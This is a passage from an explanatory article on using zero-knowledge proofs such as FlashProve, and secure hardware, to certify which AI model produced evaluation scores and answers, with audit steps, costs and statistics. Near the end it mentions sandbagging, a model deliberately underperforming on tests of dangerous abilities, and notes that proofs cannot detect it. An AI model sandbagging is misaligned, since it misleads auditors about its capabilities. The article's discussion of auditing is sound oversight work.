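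For longer answers, the verifier needs every token of the reply checked. 孙 reports that Anthropic's team tested this and found no measurable change in proving time. Counting only reply tokens, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second, which implies replies of about 360 tokens. The 2024 method would have needed 360 separate proofs for a reply of that length.

To compare proving with ordinary serving, the team ran the same model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on eight H100s. Per request, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, or 94 times at the heaviest load they tested. But these ratios cover only the stage in which vLLM reads the prompt. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than reading, so the ratio for a long reply is probably lower.

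### Limits that affect an evaluation

FlashProve's proof arrives after the model's answer, which is acceptable for a benchmark provider. Other limits restrict which evaluations it can prove. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* lists a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, an integer-only version of the model, and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

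The context limit is the most serious limitation. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, and an agent working on a software project may need far more. Greedy decoding rules out benchmarks that need several randomly sampled answers per question. The team started from weights that someone else had rounded to 4 bits and converted them into an integer model. A provider would have to recompute its score on the integer model, just as it would after rounding a digit classifier.

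The software is also a research prototype. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The repository includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but the fast one has no formal guarantee. Someone checking a claimed result could use the fast verifier for the whole test set and recheck a few proofs with the slow one.

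### The price of a proved evaluation now

Suppose a provider wants to prove that Llama 4 Maverick produced a set of answers to 1,000 questions, and each prompt and reply together fill the 1,024-token window. The second column below shows an agent evaluation of a billion tokens at the same proving speed. The dollar figures assume an H100 costs $3 an hour.

| | 1,000 questions | Billion-token agent evaluation |
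|---|---|---|
| Proving on one H100 | 2.6 hours | About 2,500 hours |
| GPU rental | $8 | $7,600 |
| Size of the proofs | 19 GB | 18 TB |
| Checking one proof at a time on 24 threads | 4.7 hours | 192 days |
| Checking 24 proofs at a time, one thread each | 15 minutes | 10 days |

The last two rows differ so much because the fast verifier gains little from extra threads. It takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one. Someone with a 24-core machine would therefore do better to check 24 proofs at once, one per core, provided they don't slow one another down.

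The first column is a realistic estimate, though it excludes the 39 minutes needed for the commitment. The second is only a rough guide because FlashProve can't yet prove the long contexts that agents need. Longer contexts would also increase the compute needed per token, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Even so, 2,500 GPU-hours is about a day's work for 100 GPUs, which a large developer could easily provide. Storing and checking 18 terabytes of proofs might be more of a problem.

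FlashProve proves that a model produced its answers, but not that the answers were scored correctly. A provider that hides the answers must also prove the scoring, and these estimates don't include that proof.

Some evaluations check that something is absent. 孙 describes Anthropic's example of a developer who proves that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in a piece of code and found none. At 110 tokens a second, a million tokens would take about 2.5 GPU-hours, if the search could be divided into short enough requests. The proofs would cover only the attempts that the developer submitted, so the developer could omit one that found a flaw.

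### Comparing one system with another

If each problem and its solution fit within 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all 164 HumanEval answers in about 25 minutes on one H100, compared with 528 machine-days on CPUs for nanoGPT. This difference doesn't reflect improved cryptography alone, since the chip, the model and the number of tokens per proof also differ.

Comparing systems on the same model removes only one of these differences. An earlier system, VerInf, also proved Llama 4 Maverick's calculations, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, compares this with FlashProve's 110 tokens a second. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. On these figures, FlashProve is about 900 times faster for a single request and about 5,700 times faster in batches. But VerInf ran on a DGX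 Spark, a desktop computer with a much weaker GPU than an H100, and 孙 notes that the two tests also set up the proving task differently. A provider choosing between two systems should run both on its own model and hardware, with the same prompts, and count only the reply tokens that each proof checks.

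## Using the proof in an outside audit and after deployment

A valid proof shows that the committed weights achieved the claimed score on a listed test set. How well that score predicts the model's performance on other questions depends on who chose the test and when the provider first saw it. A provider that tests its own model controls both, so an outside auditor is useful even if the proof is flawless.

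### The order of an audit

1. The auditor and the provider agree on the property to measure, the scoring rule, the pass mark, the number of test items and the population they will come from.
2. The provider publishes the weight commitment H(W), along with the compiled circuit, the rounding settings, the prompt format and the rule for choosing tokens.
3. Only then does the auditor draw the test items and reveal them to the provider.
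4. The provider runs the model on the items and sends back the proofs.
5. The auditor checks every proof, confirms that they all contain the same H(W), and makes sure that they cover each item exactly once.
6. The auditor recomputes the score or, if the provider hides the outputs, checks the scoring code and the proof of the score.
7. The auditor signs and publishes a record of H(W), the score, the test, the software version and the date.
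8. After deployment, the auditor or a user asks for proofs of individual answers and compares their hashes with the record.

The provider can take as long as it needs over step 4 because it can no longer change the weights. It must also fix the other settings in step 2. Otherwise, it could try many versions on the revealed questions and prove only the best result. If it builds the weights into an ezkl circuit, it publishes the verification key in step 2 as the commitment.

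### Why the test data must be fresh

South and colleagues concede that a bad model can pass every check if the provider fits it to a known benchmark and then faithfully serves it. Luck and colleagues obtained a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked correctly, so a stronger proof system wouldn't have helped. Their main experiments used decision trees on tabular data such as credit records, and their neural-network results are preliminary, so the drop might be smaller for a language model.

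Their remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the test items are drawn, and then prove the result. The test items must be independent of both the model and its training data, and drawing them at random after the commitment ensures this. Six of the nine schemes they reviewed are at least partly vulnerable. Several of these allow public test sets or don't specify when the provider sees the data. Kang and colleagues' 2022 protocol for buying a model already used the safe order.

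Once the provider has fixed the weights, the model gets each fresh item right with a probability equal to its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy on n items is likely to stray from the true one:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 items this gives

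$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \cdot 1{,}000}} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 percentage points. A model that scores 92% therefore has a true accuracy between 87.7% and 96.3%, at 95% confidence.

| Fresh items | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | ±10.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 40,000 | ±0.7 points |

These margins are conservative because the inequality holds for any true accuracy. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower margin of about ±1.7 points for a score of 92% on 1,000 items.

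A pass mark also needs a margin. With 10,000 items, Luck and colleagues use 2 percentage points. If the provider promises an error rate of at most 5%, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to 7%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing.

These figures assume one model and one attempt. If a provider commits to 20 models, tests them all on the same 1,000 items and advertises the best, the margin grows to 5.8 points. A provider that fails can also retrain and apply again until it passes by chance. The auditor should therefore publish every commitment it tests, including the failures, and draw new items for each attempt. The margins also apply only to the population that the auditor sampled, so a score on school exam questions gives no guarantee for legal advice.

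*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could help an auditor keep using a public benchmark by checking that the model never trained on it. The provider commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or weights, such as a search for copyrighted works, and the provider returns the result with a proof. The cost was as low as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. But the system doesn't protect against manipulated training data, and a search for exact copies of test questions would miss reworded ones, so fresh questions are safer than a public benchmark.

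### Secret questions and what a hash adds

The provider has to see the test questions to make the proofs, so they are no longer fresh afterward, and it could train its next model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests that auditors add canary data, which are marked items that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test.

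A hash lets the auditor commit to questions without revealing them. The auditor could write a large pool of questions and publish a hash of each one combined with a secret random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess. After the provider has published H(W), the auditor uses a public source of random numbers to select questions from the pool. Outsiders can then check that the auditor didn't choose questions to favour or harm the model.

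South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could run a secret benchmark as a common standard for comparing models, publishing only its hash. The benchmark's owner could use separate zkSNARKs to prove facts about the hidden data, such as the share of questions about medicine. The hash shows only that the questions haven't changed. The labels could still be wrong, or the model provider could have obtained the questions in advance.

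### Checking answers after deployment

Proving an answer takes longer than producing it, so South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove": the provider returns the answer immediately, saves the witness and makes the proof later. In high-risk settings, a customer can still wait for the proof before using the answer. A delay does little harm in other cases, such as when a hospital only needs the proof to show an inspector later which approved model it used.

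Proving only some of the answers takes even less computation. In a challenge, a user or auditor picks an answer and demands proof that the committed weights can produce it from the same input. The provider fails if it can't supply a proof with the right hash. The challenger should choose after receiving the answer, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could use the committed model only for those requests.

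Suppose users challenge a random share p of all answers, and k answers come from another model and can't be reproduced by the committed one. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With p = 1%, the chance of detection is about 95% for k = 300 but only 26% for k = 30. Swapped answers that the committed model would also have given don't count towards k. If a cheaper model gives the same yes-or-no answers 90% of the time, the provider could use it for about 3,000 answers before 300 of them were open to detection.

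South and colleagues suggest that the provider could pay for challenges where the law requires audits, and that users could otherwise pay a fee and receive a reward if the provider fails the challenge. They propose a reward of c/p, where c is the cost of each proof, and expect this to cover the user's costs on average. It does so only if p happens to equal the share of challenged answers that fail.

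For example, if a proof costs $1 and users challenge 1% of answers, the reward is $100. If 1% of the challenged answers fail, users spend $100 for every $100 they receive. If only 0.1% fail, they spend $1,000 for every $100. Users get nothing back if the provider is honest. They break even when the reward is c/q, where c is the cost of a proof and q is the share of challenged answers that fail.

The formula makes more sense as a fine. For each swapped answer that the committed model can't reproduce, the provider has a chance p of paying c/p, so it expects to lose c, the cost of a proof. Swapping is then profitable only if it saves more than that, which is unlikely while a proof costs many times more than an answer. However, rewards tempt users to invent answers and challenge them, so the provider should sign each answer together with its input, and users should be able to challenge only signed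 answers.

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof generated after the answer was given shows only that the committed model can give that answer, not that it did. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this hardly matters for that answer, because the user received what the audited model would have produced. It matters much more when a language model samples its words at random.

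Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to "yes" and 30% to "no", and picks "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7. A provider that can choose the number after the challenge can prove either answer. The provider must therefore not control the random numbers. For example, it could be required to calculate them from a number that the user sent with the request. The proof must also cover the sampling step. FlashProve avoids the problem by always picking the highest-scoring token.

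Rounding causes a similar problem if the provider commits to the rounded model but serves the original. Honest answers can then fail the check, because one different token can change the rest of the text. South and colleagues allow for small differences in accuracy, but that tolerance could also let a provider substitute a very similar model, so it is safer to serve the rounded model.

A product's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, filters, tools and routing between models among the possible causes. A hidden system prompt is part of the model's input, so the provider should commit to it too. Otherwise users can't tell whether the proof used the same instructions as the audit.

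### Running the test in secure hardware

The main alternative is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which code and data it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor and the provider first check a certificate, signed with the hardware vendor's key, showing that the environment is running the expected software. The auditor then sends in the encrypted test, and the provider the encrypted weights. The environment runs the test, releases a single overall result, and certifies it along with hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

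When the provider never sees the questions, the auditor can reuse them with much less risk. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does see them, because it has to put them into the circuit itself. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help with a public benchmark, since the model may already have trained on it.

The provider can later serve the model from a similar environment, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with a certificate that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. Unlike a late proof, the certificate provides evidence that the audited model gave the answer.

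In return, everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which for this prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack on such hardware. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would make the result more trustworthy, but breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the weights or the test.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. It used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rounded to 4 bits, and answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less heavily rounded model on a GPU. By the paper's prices, running the model in the secure environment costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for processors without the secure environment. The secure version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with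 58.9% on the GPU, partly because of the rounding.

| | Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Secure hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | The cryptography and proof software | The hardware vendor and the software inside |
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | About $0.76 | $5.80 |
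| Provider sees the questions | Yes | No |
| Evidence about a served answer | The committed model can give it | The audited model gave it |

The FlashProve cost assumes $3 an hour for an H100 and includes prompt tokens. The cost would be about $2.10 if it covered only reply tokens. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues could fairly describe zero-knowledge methods as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware, but FlashProve has since run faster than their prototype on a model 50 times the size. Secure hardware would probably be faster again on a suitable GPU, where they expect an overhead as small as five times. Memory would still limit model size, since the secure GPUs they considered couldn't work together.

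Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested mutually protected evaluations on secure H100 GPUs, but only with small, non-production systems. An auditor with a valuable secret test would probably prefer secure hardware, while an auditor whose audience distrusts the hardware vendors would need a zero-knowledge proof.

### Where outside auditing stands

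Brundage and colleagues sort audits of leading AI developers into four levels. A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on the company's statements. This was the best practice as of January 2026. A level 2 audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. Levels 3 and 4 aim to detect deliberate deception but were not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all these developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

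It also calls for auditors to be independent, choose their own metrics, and examine the whole company, including its internal models and security. One of their tasks is to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Proofs don't help with this, because a proof of a low score is just as valid if the model was sandbagging, and a low score is usually what a provider wants on a test of dangerous abilities.

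Ten months before FlashProve, the paper described zero-knowledge proofs as promising for the two highest levels but said they needed to become more efficient for use at scale. It also suggested that a public certificate could remove the need for an independent auditor. A certificate can replace the auditor's recalculation of the score, but someone independent still has to draw the fresh questions.

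Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The reported terms don't mention zero-knowledge proofs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't require them. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work.
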